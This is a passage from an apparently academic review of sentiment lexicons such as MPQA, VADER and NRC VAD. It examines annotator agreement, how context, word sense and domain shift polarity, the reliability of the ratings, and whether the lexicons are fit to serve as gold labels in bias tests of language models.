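κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance if each annotator used the four tags as often as in the study but distributed them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. From the totals in the table, *p*ₑ is about 0.35, so

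κ = (0.82 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.72.

Of the 81 disagreements, 68 involve the neutral tag, seven are between positive and negative, and six involve the "both" tag. The annotators rarely disagreed about the direction of a sentiment, but found it hard to decide whether an expression conveyed one at all. At least one of them chose neutral for 191 expressions, and they agreed on 123 of these, or 64%. By the same measure, they agreed on 78% for negative and 63% for positive. The figure for positive is low mainly because one annotator often chose neutral where the other chose positive.

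The annotators could also mark a tag as uncertain, and at least one of them did so for 18% of the expressions. Excluding these expressions raises agreement to 90% and kappa to 0.84. Subtracting one of the two tables that Wilson and colleagues report from the other shows that the annotators agreed on only 36 of the 80 uncertain expressions. Among the expressions both were sure about, 29 of the 37 disagreements still involve neutral. The published MPQA scheme has a separate value, "uncertain-neutral", so researchers who use the corpus can exclude such cases to get a cleaner neutral class.

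These are good results for a difficult task, though they come from a small sample and two annotators who knew the scheme well. The corpus had also already marked the subjective expressions, so the annotators did not have to find them. People new to the scheme who started from plain text might agree less.

### No such test for the word labels

The study measured annotators' agreement about expressions in context, so its kappa of 0.72 is no evidence that the lexicon's labels are reliable. When both annotators tag *feels* as neutral in a sentence about a hospital, they have not judged whether *feel* is neutral by itself. Expressions may even be easier to judge in context, since the sentence shows which sense of a word the writer meant.

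In the dissertation, Wilson reports agreement studies for several kinds of annotation in the corpus, including intensity, contextual polarity, types of attitude and their targets. Wilson also labeled the lexicon's clues, with Hoffmann's help, but the descriptions of the lexicon in the dissertation and in the 2005 and 2009 papers don't include a figure for how often two people would choose the same label. The 2009 paper does report that 67% of the subjective expressions in the corpus contain at least one clue. This is evidence that the lexicon contains the right kind of words, but not that their polarity labels are correct.

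Some labels are open to dispute. *Abate* is negative in the lexicon, yet Wilson and colleagues use "abate the damage" as an example of how a word can make an expression positive. The label might still be defensible for the word in isolation, but without ratings from other people we can't tell how many would agree with it.

Su and Markert cite a comparison in which two widely used word lists agreed on only 78.7% of their tags. They suspected that words with several senses caused part of the disagreement, so they had two annotators label 496 dictionary senses instead. One category covered objective senses without strong, widely shared connotations, such as *lawyer* or *alarm clock*. This is closer to the neutrality a bias test needs than anything in MPQA. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.77 over all seven categories and 0.86 for this one, so people can apply such a category consistently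 when they know which sense they are judging. MPQA's neutral class has only about 570 entries, so researchers could check it in the same way before using it as ground truth.

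## Why does a word's sentiment change with sentence, sense and domain?

A word's prior polarity, meaning its sentiment out of context, can be wrong for a particular sentence even if everyone agrees on it. The surrounding words, the intended sense and the subject of the text can all change the word's sentiment. How much this affects a bias test depends on how often it happens, which several researchers have counted.

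### What changes a word's polarity

Negation is the most familiar cause. Wilson and colleagues point out that the negating word can be next to the sentiment word ("not good") or far from it ("no one thinks that it's good"). VADER checks for negations only in the three words before a sentiment word, so it would miss the second example. In other phrases, a negating word doesn't reverse the sentiment. "Not only good but amazing" is strong praise, yet VADER's rule would reverse *good* because *not* comes two words earlier.

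Hypothetical statements have a similar effect. In one of Wilson and colleagues' examples, an environmentalist sees "no reason at all to believe" that polluters will become reasonable. A lexicon lists *reasonable* as positive, but the speaker uses it only to deny that the polluters will ever be reasonable.

Sometimes a word's sentiment changes because its sense does, as with *trust* in the name of an organisation. Sentiment can also change with the word's grammatical role, even when the sense stays the same. For example, *polluters* merely identifies some companies when it is the subject of "polluters are allowed to operate if they have a permit", but it is an accusation in "you are polluters".

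A word's sentiment also depends on the topic. *Fever* can sound bad in ordinary conversation, but in a medical report it is usually just a symptom. Polarity can also depend on whose side a person is on. "Israel failed to defeat Hezbollah" is bad news for Israel and good news for Hezbollah. Two readers can agree on what this sentence means and on the facts but still give it opposite labels, so better grammatical analysis would not produce a single correct answer.

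### How often the listed polarity holds

Wilson and colleagues tested a simple classifier that assigns every word in the MPQA lexicon its listed polarity wherever it occurs. They ran it on 3,761 occurrences of lexicon words in news articles and compared its answers with the polarity of the expressions that contained the words. As in their other program tests, they counted an occurrence in a plain factual statement as neutral.

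| Polarity in context | Listed as neutral | Listed as positive | Listed as negative | Listed as both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 798 | 784 | 698 | 4 |
| Positive | 81 | 371 | 40 | 0 |
| Negative | 149 | 181 | 622 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| **Total** | 1,032 | 1,347 | 1,373 | 9 |

The classifier was right 48% of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 61% of the time, since 2,284 of the occurrences were neutral in context. Most of the errors (76%) came from words labeled positive, negative or both that appeared in neutral contexts. Only 11% came from positive words in negative expressions or negative words in positive ones.

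The labels are much more reliable for telling positive sentiment from negative. When a word listed as positive or negative occurred in a positive or negative expression, its label matched the expression's sentiment in 993 of 1,214 cases, or 82%. The match rate was 94% for negative words but only 67% for positive words. The lexicon therefore predicts fairly well which sentiment a word conveys when it conveys one, but predicts poorly whether it conveys any. The 48% figure also comes from news, where much of the text is factual. The labels would probably hold more often in product reviews, where people mostly give opinions.

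The neutral words matter most for the test by Garg and colleagues, which counts a departure from neutral as bias. Of the 234 occurrences of these words in expressions with some polarity, 149 were in negative expressions and 81 in positive ones. The whole sample leans negative to about the same degree, with 952 occurrences in negative expressions and 492 in positive ones, so the lean probably comes from the news rather than from these words in particular.

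A language model learns about a word from the words that appear around it, so a model trained on a lot of news like this could associate a neutral word such as *deeply* with negative text. The association would be accurate for that text, but a test with "neutral" as the gold label would still record a bias.

Errors about single words add up when a program classifies whole sentences. In the full corpus of 11,112 sentences, 3,234 (29%) contain both positive and negative lexicon words, but annotators found both positive and negative expressions of opinion in only 880 (8%). A program that relied on the lexicon's labels would count all 3,234 as mixed.

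Information about context recovers part of what the labels miss. In their 2005 paper, Wilson and colleagues trained a program to decide only whether a word was neutral in context, using 28 features of the word and its surroundings, including the neighbouring words, the grammar of the sentence and the topic of the document. The program was right 75.9% of the time. I estimate from the table that the labels alone would have been right 54% of the time, though on a different and smaller sample.

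### Telling senses apart

Word sense is the cause researchers have studied most directly. *Subjectivity Word Sense Disambiguation* (Akkaya, Wiebe and Mihalcea, 2009) gives the examples *headache* and *pain*. A difficult task can be "a headache" and a tiresome man "such a pain", but a doctor can use both words for symptoms without expressing an opinion.

Akkaya and colleagues found that 42.9% of the occurrences of lexicon words in the MPQA corpus were outside any subjective expression. The share was 53% for weak clues and 22% for strong ones, so the lexicon's reliability tags are informative. They treat all these occurrences as objective senses by definition. This probably overstates the role of sense, since *polluters*, for example, has the same dictionary meaning whether a writer uses it to identify companies or to accuse them.

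A few common words account for many of the occurrences of lexicon entries outside subjective expressions. The 20 most frequent entries made up 25% of these occurrences, and the top 80 made up 44%. Deleting those 80 words would be a poor remedy, because they also appear in 29.5% of the subjective expressions.

Akkaya and colleagues instead built a program to decide whether a word has a subjective or objective sense in a given sentence. For example, *catch* is subjective in "What's the catch?" and objective when a fisherman sells his catch. They took 39 words from the lexicon that had sentences tagged with dictionary senses from earlier competitions. They labeled each sense as subjective or objective, then trained a separate classifier for each word on clues such as neighbouring words and their parts of speech.

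The program was 88.3% accurate, compared with 79.9% for always choosing a word's more common type of sense. The gain was largest for the nine most ambiguous words, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 80.7%. Choosing the type of sense was much easier than choosing the exact dictionary sense, which the program did with 67.9% accuracy.

They then used the program to correct a polarity classifier based on Wilson and colleagues' design. They changed a positive or negative answer to neutral if the classifier was unsure of it, the word was used in an objective sense, and the expression contained no other clue. On 723 occurrences of the 39 words, overall accuracy rose from 77.6% to 80.6%. Precision for negative answers rose from 60.4% to 82.1%, so far fewer of those answers were wrong. Recall stayed at 29.4%, so the classifier still missed about seven in ten negative occurrences.

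Two years later, in *Improving the Impact of Subjectivity Word Sense Disambiguation on Contextual Opinion Analysis*, Akkaya, Wiebe and colleagues (2011) repeated the work on a larger scale with paid online annotators. They counted 680 lexicon words as ambiguous because between 25% and 75% of their occurrences in the corpus were in subjective expressions. They tested 90 frequent ones, including *attack*, which can mean harsh criticism or refer to cancer cells damaging a liver. Across 3,737 occurrences of these 90 words, a better way of combining the two programs raised polarity accuracy from 72.1% to 77.8%.

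Even a word's sense doesn't always determine the sentiment of its sentence. In "Will someone shut that darn alarm off?", *alarm* has its objective sense, a device, but the speaker is plainly annoyed. The two studies are also old, and newer language models compute a word's vector from the whole sentence, which gives them information about sense that a fixed list lacks. If such a model differs from a lexicon on *pain* in a list of symptoms, the model is using more of the relevant evidence.

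### When a whole domain differs

A use of a word that is unusual in general English can be the normal one in some domains. The finance researchers Loughran and McDonald showed this for company reports in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011). They collected 50,115 annual reports, about 2.5 billion words, that American companies filed with the financial regulator between 1994 and 2008. They took the Harvard list of negative words from the General Inquirer, added inflected forms such as plurals, and counted how often the words appeared in the reports.

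By their classification, 73.8% of the negative words counted are typically not negative in finance. This is a share of occurrences, not of the list's entries. *Tax* made up 4.8% of the count, *costs* 4.6% and *capital* 3.6%. *Vice* was among the 30 most frequent "negative" words because it appears in "vice-president".

The two researchers used their own judgement to make a new list of 2,337 words that are negative in finance, about half of which are also on the expanded Harvard list. They then tested both lists against share prices. For each list, they sorted the reports into five groups by their proportion of negative words and measured each company's returns, relative to the market, in the four days from the filing date. Returns were lower for reports with a higher proportion of negative words from the finance list, but there was no clear pattern with the Harvard list.

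The correlation is weak even for the finance list, at -0.021, compared with -0.004 for the Harvard list. Many things move share prices, so a small correlation is unsurprising, but the test can't confirm individual entries. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, later learned word lists from price reactions. Their lists predicted price movements in new data better than Loughran and McDonald's list did, and they include pairs of words, which help separate a word's different uses. A list made for the right domain can evidently still be improved, although predicting prices is not quite the same as identifying what readers find negative.

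Much of the Harvard list's trouble came from a few very common words. Loughran and McDonald could reduce it without changing any labels, by giving each word in a report the weight

weight = (1 + log *tf*) / (1 + log *a*) × log(*N* / *df*).

Here *tf* is how often the word occurs in the report, *a* adjusts for the report's length, *N* is the number of reports and *df* is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every report gets a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. With these weights the two lists generally gave similar results. The weighting works for scoring long documents, but it doesn't help a test that uses one word's label as the correct answer.

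Some of the errors also differed between industries. *Mine* is on the Harvard list, and in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines it accounted for over a quarter of the "negative" words. *Cancer* was the tenth most common negative word in reports from pharmaceutical companies. A comparison of tone between industries would therefore partly measure what the companies do. This differential error arises even when the reports are equally favourable.

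Loughran and McDonald also noticed that companies often present bad news with negated positive words ("did not benefit") but rarely present good news with negated negative ones ("not downgraded"). Wilson and colleagues' table has the same asymmetry. In it, 13% of positive words' occurrences were in negative expressions, while only 3% of negative words' occurrences were in positive ones. A positive label is therefore less dependable than a negative one in both kinds of text.

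### Lexicons for separate communities and decades

Loughran and McDonald had to examine thousands of words by hand, which is impractical for hundreds of domains. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016) introduced SentProp, an automatic method that needs only a body of text from the domain and two short lists of seed words, one positive (such as *love* and *awesome*) and one negative (such as *hate* and *awful*).

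SentProp first computes word embeddings from the domain's own text, based on which words occur within four words of each other. It then builds a network in which each word has links to the words with the most similar embeddings, with heavier links for closer matches. Sentiment spreads from the seeds through this network by a random walk, a series of steps from word to word in which heavier links are more likely. The scores are updated with the rule

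**p**ₜ₊₁ = β**Tp**ₜ + (1 − β)**s**,

where **p** holds the current score of every word, **T** the strengths of the links and **s** the seeds. The number β sets how far a word's score depends on its neighbours and how far the walk is pulled back to the seeds. The program repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

It does this once from the positive seeds and once from the negative ones. A word's final score is its positive result divided by the sum of the two, rescaled so that the average word in the domain scores zero. To test how much the scores depend on the choice of seeds, Hamilton and colleagues ran the method 50 times, each time using a random seven of the ten positive seeds and seven of the ten negative ones. They had less confidence in a word's score if it varied a lot between runs.

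SentProp was tested on how well it could reproduce lexicons made by people. With embeddings from financial documents, it scored a random positive word from Loughran and McDonald's list higher than a random negative one about 92% of the time. With embeddings from a smaller collection of general English from the 2000s, it did so for 84% of such pairs from the General Inquirer. Sorting words into positive, neutral and negative was harder. F1 was 0.63 for finance and 0.53 for general English, even though the program was given the number of words in each class.

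Hamilton and colleagues made a sentiment lexicon for each of the 250 largest Reddit communities, using comments posted in 2014. In a community about women's perspectives, *soft* was positive and *crazy* and *insane* were negative. In a sports community, all three were reversed, presumably because a soft player is weak and a crazy goal is good. Dialects and reclaimed slurs can produce similar differences between groups of speakers.

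To compare whole communities, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two lexicons rank all words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. τ was 0.41 between the women's community and the sports community for the strongest quarter of their shared words. If there are no ties, the two lexicons agreed on which word was more positive in about 70% of word pairs. τ was higher, at 0.58, between the women's community and a men's community hostile to it. Fighting about the same subjects seems to have mattered more for the two groups' vocabulary than being on opposite sides.

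In a collection of American English from 1850 to 2000, more than 5% of positive and negative words switched polarity over time, and more than 25% of all words changed label if moves to and from neutral are included. *Terrific* once had a strongly negative connotation, and *pathetic* used to mean something closer to *passionate*.

The 5% figure is more trustworthy than the 25% figure. SentProp separates positive from negative words well but identifies neutral ones much less accurately, so some of the changes in the 25% are probably classification errors. Hamilton and colleagues averaged the scores over three decades at each end, which should have removed some of this noise. The rate of full reversal is also slow, at one word in twenty over more than a century. For ordinary vocabulary, a lexicon's age may matter less than whether it suits the community, though slang could well change faster.

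All these scores describe a word's position relative to other words in a community's text, and nobody asked the community's members how they understood the word. The scores are good evidence that usage differs but weaker evidence about any particular word, so the measure of confidence is useful.

### Recent tests on medical text

Hospital notes are hard to score with general lexicons because clinicians routinely use unpleasant words. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 review, gives the examples of "no further deterioration", which is reassuring, and "patient comfortable", which may refer to care for someone who is dying. It reports that general sentiment tools correlated at 0.28 to 0.46 with clinicians' labels for intensive care notes, while tools made for clinical text reached 0.62 to 0.84.

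VADER did badly in a recent test on clinical notes. Morsy, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes*, applied it to 16,447 notes about patients with mental health diagnoses. VADER classed fewer than 1% of the notes as neutral. Two annotators judged 165 of them by how a patient would feel on reading them, and 60% of the resulting labels were neutral. VADER's F1, averaged over the three classes, was 0.226, lower than the score of about 0.25 it would have got by always answering "neutral".

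Text length probably explains part of this failure. VADER's cut-offs are narrow, so a text is neutral only if its valences add up to almost zero. A tweet with no sentiment words easily meets this condition, but a long note with dozens of scored words seldom does, even if its tone is flat. The result therefore reflects both unfamiliar vocabulary and a scoring formula that suits short texts, and both problems could affect the long answers that language models write.

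Other tools also did poorly on the task. A lexicon made for clinical text scored 0.208, and the best small language model in the study scored 0.369.

A lexicon made for a specific domain can also perform poorly. Kennedy, Chiu and Chapman (2023), in *Negativity and Positivity in the ICU*, developed automatic sentiment measures for intensive care. Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, tested a lexicon from this line of work, with 103 negative and 72 positive keywords and phrases. On physicians' notes whose sentiment all five clinicians agreed on, the lexicon was 35% accurate, compared with 82% for language models trained on clinical text.

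There were only 17 such notes, so the percentages are rough, but the gap was similar on a larger set where at least four clinicians agreed. Nagoor and colleagues observe that the earlier work had analysed fragments of notes, which may explain why a keyword list looked better there. The clinicians themselves found the task difficult, with a kappa of only 0.19 over all 300 notes, so many notes had no clear correct answer.

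*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) separates emotional words from emotional content. It consists of short clinical stories that convey an emotion without naming it, along with matched neutral stories. VADER gave the two kinds of story significantly different scores, even though none of the 441 strongly positive or negative VADER words in them was the name of an emotion. The difference came from words for events, such as *died* and *violations*, and VADER's scores tended to be the opposite of what the intended emotion would suggest. In text like this, a VADER score largely measures what happens in the story.

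### An average over which uses?

A prior label can be wrong in most individual cases and still be right on average. Suppose each use of a word in a set of texts *D* has a contextual polarity of +1, 0 or -1. The word's average polarity in those texts is then

average(*w*, *D*) = Σ share of use *u* in *D* × polarity of *u*,

where the sum runs over all the uses. The same calculation works for a group of words. In Wilson and colleagues' sample, counting "both" as 0, the words listed as positive average +0.14, those listed as negative -0.42 and those listed as neutral -0.07. The first two averages have the sign that the labels predict, and the third is close to zero, although the labels matched the context less than half the time.

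A word's average sentiment depends on how often each of its uses appears in a given set of texts. If *pain* scores -1 as a complaint about someone and 0 as a symptom, its average would be -0.8 on a forum where 80% of its uses are complaints, and -0.2 in hospital notes where 20% are. Both averages are correct for the texts they describe.

Lexicon makers don't calculate such an average. VADER's raters scored each word by whatever uses came to mind, and MPQA's makers chose the polarity that seemed most common. The labels are therefore based roughly on the everyday language of the people who made them, and nobody has recorded exactly which uses that includes. A language model learns from different texts. If a model trained on many company reports treats *liability* as neutral, it may accurately match the word's use in those reports, while the lexicon accurately matches its use in ordinary conversation.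 To call the difference a bias, a researcher has to say which uses the model should reflect and show that the label is correct for them.

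## How reliable are the ratings behind a lexicon?

A lexicon's score for a word can be off even when a sentence uses the word in its usual sense. The score is usually an average over a few raters, who differ in their opinions and in how they use the scale. More raters would reduce the random part of this error. The rest depends on who the raters are and what the researchers ask them.

### What ten ratings can establish

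Each VADER valence is the mean of ten ratings, and another ten people from the same pool would produce a slightly different mean. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *n* the number of raters. VADER accepts words with a standard deviation of up to 2.5, and at that limit the standard error is 2.5 / √10 ≈ 0.8. The usual 95% confidence interval then extends about 1.8 points on either side of the mean. If such a word has a valence of 1.0, the mean from a very large panel could plausibly lie anywhere between -0.8 and 2.8.

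Suppose five raters give a word +3 and the other five give it -1. The mean is +1 and the standard deviation about 2.1, so the word passes VADER's filter as mildly positive, although half the raters called it negative and none chose +1. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from -0.5 to 2.5, so the true mean could be negative. With a hundred raters split the same way, the interval would narrow to between 0.6 and 1.4, making the mean clearly positive even though half the raters still found the word negative. Researchers can spot such words from the individual ratings in VADER's lexicon file, but the program doesn't use those ratings. Users who follow the vaderSentiment documentation to add words will use the same procedure, with ten raters and the same limit on the standard deviation, so their additions will be just as uncertain.

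Raters disagree about how positive or negative a word is, and the standard deviation of their ratings measures how much. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) reports an average standard deviation of 0.81 on a scale from -4 to +4. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) reports 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 9, which also has nine points. *Augmenting semantic lexicons using word embeddings and transfer learning* (Alshaabi, Van Oort and colleagues, 2021) reports 1.38 for labMT, a list of about 10,000 common words with 50 ratings each.

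With ten raters, these figures correspond to standard errors of 0.26, 0.53 and 0.44. VADER's score of 3.1 for *great* is safely positive with any of these errors, but its 0.9 for *okay* is safely positive only with the smallest. VADER asked its raters to guess what most people would say, which probably keeps its errors towards the lower end of this range.

Warriner and colleagues also found that raters disagree more about words near the middle of the scale than about strongly positive or negative ones. The sign of a mildly positive or negative word is therefore uncertain for two reasons, because its mean is close to neutral and its ratings vary more. Raters also disagree about some stronger words, especially taboo and sexual terms. In labMT, *cigarettes* has a fairly negative mean of 3.31 on the scale from 1 to 9, but its standard deviation of 2.6 is above VADER's limit for including a word.

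### Rating scales and best-worst scaling

Two people with the same opinion of *good* may give it different numbers on a rating scale, and some people favour one part of the scale. The same person may also rate a word differently at different times. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had raters score 180 words and phrases twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating was different in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer intervals.

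In best-worst scaling, raters pick the most and the least positive of four words instead of giving each word a number. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the two methods on 1,621 positive and negative words from the General Inquirer and 1,586 short phrases that contained them, collecting the same number of answers for each method. They then randomly split each method's answers into two halves, calculated scores from each half, and measured how well the two sets of scores correlated. This correlation, called split-half reliability, is 1 if the halves rank all the terms identically and about 0 if the answers are random.

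Best-worst scaling had a split-half reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the rating scale. The rating scale needed ten ratings per term in each half to reach 0.95, while best-worst scaling reached that level with 30% as many answers. The difference was small for single words (0.98 against 0.96) but very large for positive phrases with a negation, such as *nothing wrong* (0.79 against 0.17).

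Judging by the result for single words, a second panel of ten would probably rank VADER's words in much the same order, since each half of the rating-scale data had as many ratings per word as VADER does. But individual scores can still be wrong when the correlation over a whole list is high. If the scores in a list have a standard deviation of 2 points, a reliability of 0.96 implies a typical error of 2 × √0.04 = 0.4 points. An error of that size won't make *great* negative, but it can change the sign of a word with a score near zero.

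Split-half reliability also can't detect an error that both halves share. If most raters have the same prejudice, it will appear in both sets of scores and increase the correlation. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that the true scores are unknown, and that existing lexicons "cannot be treated as the truth" because each was made with one of these imperfect methods.

### NRC VAD, the newer standard

The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon, or NRC VAD, is now the largest English lexicon of its kind made from human judgements. Arousal is how active or calm a word's associations are, and dominance is how powerful or weak they are. Tests of sentiment bias mainly need the valence scores. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) describes the first version, which used best-worst scaling to score 20,007 words. Each word appeared in eight sets of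 four words, and at least six people judged each set, so every score is based on at least 48 judgements.

The second version, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), has 55,001 entries, including about 10,000 phrases. For the new entries, Mohammad went back to a rating scale, this time from -3 to +3, with about eight ratings per term.

| Source of the scores | Terms | Judgements per term | Split-half reliability for valence |
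|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues | 13,915 | Mostly 18 to 30 ratings | 0.91 |
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad, rating scale | 3,207 | 20 ratings | 0.95 |
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad, best-worst scaling | 3,207 | 80 best-worst judgements | 0.98 |
| NRC VAD, first version | 20,007 | At least 48 best-worst judgements | 0.95 |
| NRC VAD, entries new in 2025 | About 35,000 | About 8 ratings | 0.99 |

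The last figure is surprisingly high for so few ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula relates the reliability of a panel of *k* raters, *r*ₖ, to the correlation between two single raters, *r*₁:

*r*₁ = *r*ₖ / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*r*ₖ).

With about four raters in each half, a split-half reliability of 0.99 implies that two single raters would correlate at about 0.96. For Kiritchenko and Mohammad's rating scale, with ten raters in each half, the estimated correlation between two single raters is about 0.66.

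Differences in procedure probably explain part of this gap. Mohammad asked raters to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with. About 2% of the questions had answers set in advance, and he discarded all ratings from anyone who scored below 80% on them. On half of these questions, raters who answered wrongly were corrected immediately. Warriner and colleagues instead asked people how they felt while reading each word and told them to go with their first reaction. NRC VAD's higher reliability may therefore mean that its raters agreed about the common view of a word, even if their own reactions varied.

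Unlike VADER, the 2025 version can supply neutral words. Raters could choose 0 for "not associated with positive or negative feelings", and Mohammad did not remove words with a mean of zero. However, Mohammad added the new entries to the old ones without rating the old words again. A score near 0 usually means that raters found no association if the word is new, but only that the word came near the middle of the ranking if it is old. Most of the common English words are in the old part, so a researcher who needs neutral words would have to check those separately.

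The questionnaire describes negative feelings as a broad category that includes "inferiority" and "sickness". A rater who follows it should give the name of an illness a low score, regardless of the tone people normally use it in. If a test of disability bias treats that score as the correct answer, its result will depend partly on the questionnaire's wording.

### Who the raters are

Warriner and colleagues recorded their raters' gender, age and education. The average ratings of these groups were very close. For example, men gave words a mean valence of 5.13 and women 5.00. The groups agreed less about individual words. Scores correlated at 0.79 between men and women, 0.82 between younger and older raters, and 0.83 between less and more educated raters. All three correlations are below the split-half reliability of 0.91, which suggests some real differences between the groups, though small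 panels of raters also lower a correlation.

Fewer than 100 of the 13,915 words in Warriner and colleagues' lexicon had a significantly different valence for two groups at the 1% level. The researchers conclude that group differences are quite limited and that the overall scores are normally good enough. Chance alone would produce about 139 significant differences, so the count by itself is no evidence of any real difference. The gender differences are credible, however, because they cluster in a few subjects. Men tended to give higher ratings to weapons, taboo words and sexual terms.

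The test could also have missed many real differences. A typical word had about eight male and twelve female raters. With a standard deviation of around 1.6, the two means would have to differ by about two points on the nine-point scale for the difference to be significant at the 1% level. The test would usually miss differences of half a point or one point, which could matter for a mildly positive or negative word.

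Mohammad had far more data for a similar comparison, because 991 of the people who worked on the first version of NRC VAD filled in a questionnaire about themselves. On valence, two women chose the same answer 56.6% of the time, two men 56.9%, and a woman and a man 56.4%. The gap between pairs of women and mixed pairs was not statistically significant. Age made more of a difference, with two people over 35 agreeing 57.6% of the time and two people aged 35 or under 56.1%. These percentages look low because many sets contain words that are nearly equal in valence. Gender and age seem to matter little for the average word, but there could still be large differences for particular words.

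Neither survey broke down its ratings by ethnicity, religion or disability, although these are among the main subjects of bias tests. About 95% of the raters for the 2025 entries lived in the United States. Mohammad notes that American workers on the platform tend to be whiter and younger than Americans overall. If a word matters mostly to a small community, few of its roughly eight raters are likely to belong to that community.

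Valence seems fairly stable across languages. Warriner and colleagues compared their scores with ratings of equivalent words in other languages and found correlations of 0.85 for Dutch, 0.92 for Spanish and Portuguese, and 0.96 for Finnish. They see this as support for using English ratings where a language has none. However, all four are European languages, and some words can be rated differently even when the correlation is high.

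Versions of NRC VAD exist in over 100 languages, and a translated word keeps the score of its English original. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) used the English list for Twitter and the Chinese translation for Weibo, a Chinese social network. This avoids having to match two separate rating scales, but it assumes that a word and its translation are equally positive. If Chinese speakers feel differently about a word, that difference will look like a difference between the posts.

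### How far lexicons agree

Lexicons made from ratings mostly rank words in a similar order. Warriner and colleagues' scores correlate at 0.95 with those of ANEW, the 1999 set of rated words, and at 0.92 with those of labMT, but at 0.81 with those of the first version of NRC VAD. If Warriner's list and NRC VAD measured the same thing, their reliabilities would allow a correlation of about √(0.95 × 0.91) = 0.93, so chance variation in the ratings does not fully explain why the two lists differ. The two surveys also asked different questions, and the raters for the first version of NRC VAD lived around the world, while Warriner's were all in the United States.

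Lexicons can still place the same word on different sides of neutral. *Benchmarking sentiment analysis methods for large-scale texts* (Reagan, Danforth and colleagues, 2015) lists the words on which pairs of lexicons differ most. *Lust* scores 7.12 in ANEW, whose raters were psychology students in Florida, and 4.64 in labMT, whose raters were online workers more than a decade later. Warriner and colleagues used the same online platform as labMT, yet *gay*, an identity term, scores 6.11 in their list and 4.44 in labMT. Since 5 is neutral on both scales, the word is mildly positive in one lexicon and mildly negative in the other. *Patient* scores 6.71 in Warriner's list and 5.04 in labMT, perhaps because some raters thought of the virtue and others of a person in hospital.

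Lists with plain labels can contradict each other. Reagan and colleagues give 22 words that have opposite labels in MPQA and Hu and Liu's list. MPQA labels *funny*, *joke* and *tenderness* positive and *empathy*, *charisma*, *envy* and *defeat* negative, and Hu and Liu's list reverses all seven. Most people would agree with MPQA on *tenderness* and *envy*, and with Hu and Liu on *empathy* and *charisma*, so neither list is consistently better. Each has around 7,000 entries, so 22 reversals are a small share, but any of them would matter if the list were used as ground truth.

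Errors can also arise when a program matches entries to words. Reagan and colleagues treated some MPQA entries as stems that cover any word beginning with the same letters. The negative entry *mar*, meaning to spoil, matched 1,211 different words in the *New York Times*, most often *married* and *marriage*. With this matching, MPQA ranked the newspaper's Society section, which is full of weddings, 18th of 24 sections for happiness. Four of the other five lexicons ranked it first. The label for *mar* is reasonable, and a program that matched only its verb forms, such as *marred*, would have avoided the mistake. The negative label for the stem *laugh* is harder to defend, because it made *laughter* negative, although labMT's raters scored that word higher than any other.

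To find such problems, Reagan and colleagues calculated how much each word contributed to the difference between two texts:

contribution(*w*) = (score of *w* − average score of text A) × (share of *w* in text B − share of *w* in text A).

The contributions of all the words add up to the difference between the average scores of B and A, so a researcher can see which words are responsible. In Hu and Liu's list, they were *vice* and *miss*, and the newspaper uses *miss* as a title. Without these two words, the Society section rose from 11th place to first. This check is useful, but nobody had established that first place was correct, and a researcher who removes words until the result looks right may only be confirming an expectation.

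### Coverage and continuous scores

Reagan and colleagues conclude that a lexicon works well on long texts only if it includes enough of their words and scores those words on a continuous scale. When they used the labMT lexicon to separate positive from negative film reviews, performance dropped as they gradually reduced its scores to +1 and -1, and also when they removed words.

Comparisons between different lexicons support this less clearly. Hu and Liu's list has only positive and negative labels, but it did best on the film reviews, with an F1 of about 0.70. Warriner and colleagues' list has twice as many words and continuous scores, but its F1 was 0.34. Much of that gap came from the cut-off between positive and negative. When Reagan and colleagues used some of the reviews to set the cut-off, Warriner's list reached 0.63 and VADER 0.67, while Hu and Liu's score stayed about the same.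 Continuous scores carry more information, but a researcher has to find the neutral point for the texts being studied.

Coverage matters most for short texts. In a set of labeled tweets, VADER had at least one entry in 81%, MPQA in 73% and Hu and Liu's list in 67%. A tweet with no matching entry gets no sentiment score. Reagan and colleagues therefore advise against using word lists on single sentences. For film reviews, labMT needed about 9,750 words of combined text to classify 90% of the samples correctly, and Warriner and colleagues' list needed about 16,250.

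A lexicon's coverage matters little when researchers use it as an answer key, because they choose the words from the list. Continuous scores still help, because researchers can leave out words close to neutral, whose sign is least certain. Reagan and colleagues did something similar when they dropped every word within one point of the midpoint.

### Errors and ageing

Nobody has fully cleaned up VADER's lexicon file. Besides the duplicate emoticons with opposite signs, sentibank found the entry "aug-00", probably an emoticon such as "8-0" that a spreadsheet program turned into a date. By merging duplicates and removing redundant capitalised forms, sentibank reduced the lexicon from 7,517 entries to 7,495. Such errors are too rare to affect most scores, but they are a good reason for researchers to read through the entries before using them as gold labels.

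Missing words become a bigger problem as a list ages. *Covid* entered everyday English in early 2020, so no list from before then includes it. labMT now includes pandemic terms, and *coronavirus* has one of its lowest scores. Because new surveys take time and money, Alshaabi and colleagues trained two models to predict a word's score, one from its spelling and the other from its dictionary definition. They report that both were about as accurate as individual online raters. Predicted scores can fill gaps without a new survey, but they are a weak standard for testing another language model, since both models may have learned the same associations from similar text.

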